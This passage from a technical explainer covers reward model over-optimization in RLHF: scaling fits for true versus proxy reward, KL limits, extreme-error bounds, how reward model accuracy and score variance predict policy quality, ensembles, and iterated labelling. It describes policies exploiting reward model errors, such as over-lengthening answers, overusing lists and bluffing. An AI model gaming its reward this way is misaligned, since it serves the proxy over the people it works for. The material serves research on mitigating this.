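If the reward model's errors have a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of the gain in its score is real, compared with only 20% if they have four times the variance. True quality keeps rising in both cases. It falls only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the labelled responses. For example, longer answers may always be better among the labelled responses, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

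### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this using a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters as a simulated rater. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of its labels, optimized policies against these reward models, and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence. This is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of each response's current probability divided by its original probability. For best-of-n sampling, they calculated it as

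KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the true score:

best-of-n: true score = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d (α − β log d)

With a larger α, the true score rises faster, and with a larger β, the reward model's errors start to lower it sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the true score is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak score is 1.25, reached at about 1,400 candidates. Doubling β to 0.4 halves the peak score and moves the peak to only 12 candidates. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

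More labels gave higher true scores and less over-optimization, but α and β did not follow a simple formula in the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Larger models did not pass this threshold with many fewer labels, which contradicted some of OpenAI's other results, so the threshold may be specific to this experiment. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not.

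DPO also has this problem, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates for DPO and similar methods show the same rise and fall, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for response length did not remove the fall and may have made it worse.

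### How far to optimize

If labels are scarce, a developer can stop optimizing earlier. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty on KL divergence worked like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not improve the true score at any given distance.

Aouad and colleagues, whose square-root curve appeared earlier, also derive how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. In their model, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

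σ √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of response quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of labels and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit has two parts. Moving a policy by K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good the reward model is. And at most about 2pM of the labelled responses suit the prompt, while nothing is known about unlabelled ones. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise the limit.

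When p is 0.01, that point is a KL divergence of 3.0 for 1,000 labels and 7.6 for 100,000. In best-of-n sampling, these divergences correspond to about 56 and 5,400 candidates. A hundred times as many labels allow about a hundred times as many candidates, but raise the largest possible gain by only 58%.

Nobody knows p for a real task, so the formula is more useful for adjusting a setting that already works than for choosing one from scratch. The proof assumes that labels reveal nothing about responses outside the dataset, whereas a neural reward model generalises to new ones. The experiments used only new prompts for testing, so the evidence for the rule is how well the curve fits. Aouad and colleagues haven't tested the rule with human labels or by training a policy.

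A developer can also look for the peak directly by having people compare several versions of the policy with the starting model. With 400 comparisons, a measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a large fall would be noticeable but a small one would not. Even one such test would use a fifth of a 2,000-label budget.

Limiting KL divergence doesn't protect against very large errors in the reward model. Suppose the starting model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a certain response, and training raises that chance to 1%. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but if the reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points, the average score rises by 10. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if extreme errors are common enough, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without being any better than the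 starting model. The reward models measured in the paper did not appear to have errors of this kind.

### Does accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

Reward models X and Y were equally accurate but led to very different results. How well accuracy predicts results in practice depends partly on how the developer uses the reward model.

A reward model's accuracy is a good predictor of how well it performs in best-of-n sampling. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on questions with four possible answers, then had each model pick the best of 16 responses on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two scores was 0.87.

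The results were different for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies from the same starting policy. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they came from the same family of models as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Reward models that failed either condition, including some with the highest benchmark scores, produced much worse policies. A developer with few labels may therefore get a worse policy by borrowing a highly ranked public reward model than by following its training recipe on their own model.

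Other studies also find weak links for policy training:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse policies.
- *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy and policy quality. The reward models were all 73% to 76% accurate, which left little variation for accuracy to explain. A stricter score that also checked their reasoning had a correlation of 0.95.
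- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared two benchmarks using 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained under 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained over 60%.

The third result suggests that a correlation can be weak because the reward model was tested on other models' answers. Its accuracy on those answers may be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the answers that the policy will write.

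### Why the spread of scores matters

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still train a policy slowly. In reinforcement learning, a response becomes more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. If two equally likely responses score 0.9 and 0.1, each differs from the average by 0.4. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, each differs by only 0.01, so the update is one-fortieth as large, although the ranking is the same.

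Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

1 / (variance of the scores)^(1/3)

where the variance is over the starting policy's own responses. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with another reward model as the simulated rater. They trained five reward models on labels for different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They also built one that kept the simulated rater's perfect ranking but squeezed its scores together. The table shows four of the reward models, all adjusted to a common scale:

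| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on own responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Labels on other models' responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation comes largely from including the squeezed reward model, which developers would not build on purpose, and all these figures were calculated from a handful of models.

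The reward model's accuracy matters more as training continues. Razin and colleagues found that with imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Of the public reward models tested, the one with the greatest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match.

Labels on the policy's own responses improved both the variance and the accuracy that matters in training, which is the most useful result in the table for a small budget. A developer who judged the reward models only by their accuracy on other models' responses would have ranked these labels last.

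*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward model's errors about responses with below-average scores usually have little effect, because training makes those responses rarer anyway. Underrating a mediocre response can even help if it is much more common than the best response, because the policy may otherwise learn to write the mediocre one almost every time and take very long to switch to the best one.

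They propose a measure that does not count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse response still scores below the policy's average. In the chatbot example, with scores one point apart, this raises X to 100% and leaves Y at 92%. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies, the new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a developer still has to check the trained policy.

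### What an ensemble can and cannot prevent

Ensembles did little to improve the choice of queries for summaries, but they can also make policy training more cautious. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models:

- The mean treats a response that divides the ensemble like any other with the same average.
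- The worst case uses the lowest score.
- Uncertainty weighting subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2, 2 and −1, and give another 1, 1 and 1. Both responses have a mean score of 1. Taking the lowest score gives the first response −1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it 0. The second response scores 1 under both of these cautious rules because the models agree on it, so both rank it higher.

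Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula:

cautious score = −β log( mean of exp(−score / β) )

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the worst case. When β is 1, the divided response again scores about 0.

Coste and colleagues used a simulated rater and made 25% of its labels wrong. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 candidates, both cautious rules prevented over-optimization, and ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Ensembles helped at every dataset size tested, so they can help when there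 are few labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human labels. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries, the largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet more than half the time, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different summaries as the best of 16.

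Summaries chosen by an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the ensemble members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar. However, another model judged these comparisons, and the advantage over shared pretraining is small given the compute needed to pretrain five language models.

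Even the separately pretrained ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness training data, but about half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length under one ensemble, while under another, trained to reward factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. None of the rules for combining the members' scores can detect such errors, because the members agree.

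Coste and colleagues may have been more optimistic because they used a simulated rater. Its preferences come from a neural network, and other networks may learn these more easily than people's preferences. Their result is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors that vary between reward models, but weaker evidence about errors the models share.

Later work has reduced the computation that ensembles need but has not removed this limit. To save computation, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several small output layers on one shared language model and uses the lowest score, but sharing the model makes the layers more likely to make the same mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes responses whose internal features differ from those of the starting policy's responses. This could catch an unusual response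 that every reward model overrates, but it would also discourage good unusual responses.

### Spending labels on the current policy

New labels can correct a shared error once the policy has made it common. If over-optimization raises the share of bluffs from 2% to 50%, about 25 of every 50 randomly chosen pairs sent for labeling will compare a bluff with another kind of answer, up from about two at the start.

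Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each. By their reinforcement learning formula, the true score rises by

β d log k

so most of the benefit comes from the first few rounds. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. They assume that every round's reward model is as good as the first. A developer who splits a fixed budget has fewer new labels in each round, so the actual gain would probably be smaller.

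In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a simulated rater, each time collecting labels for the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. Over-optimization generally decreased from round to round, but the gains shrank after the third, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest ones. Some of the improvement must therefore come from having more labels, about 4,000 by the last round, rather than from having newer ones.

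Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve, while continuing from the latest policy often failed to undo early over-optimization. With few labels, the first reward model is the least reliable, so a cautious plan would be to optimize only lightly against it, collect new labels on the resulting responses, and then train again from the original policy.
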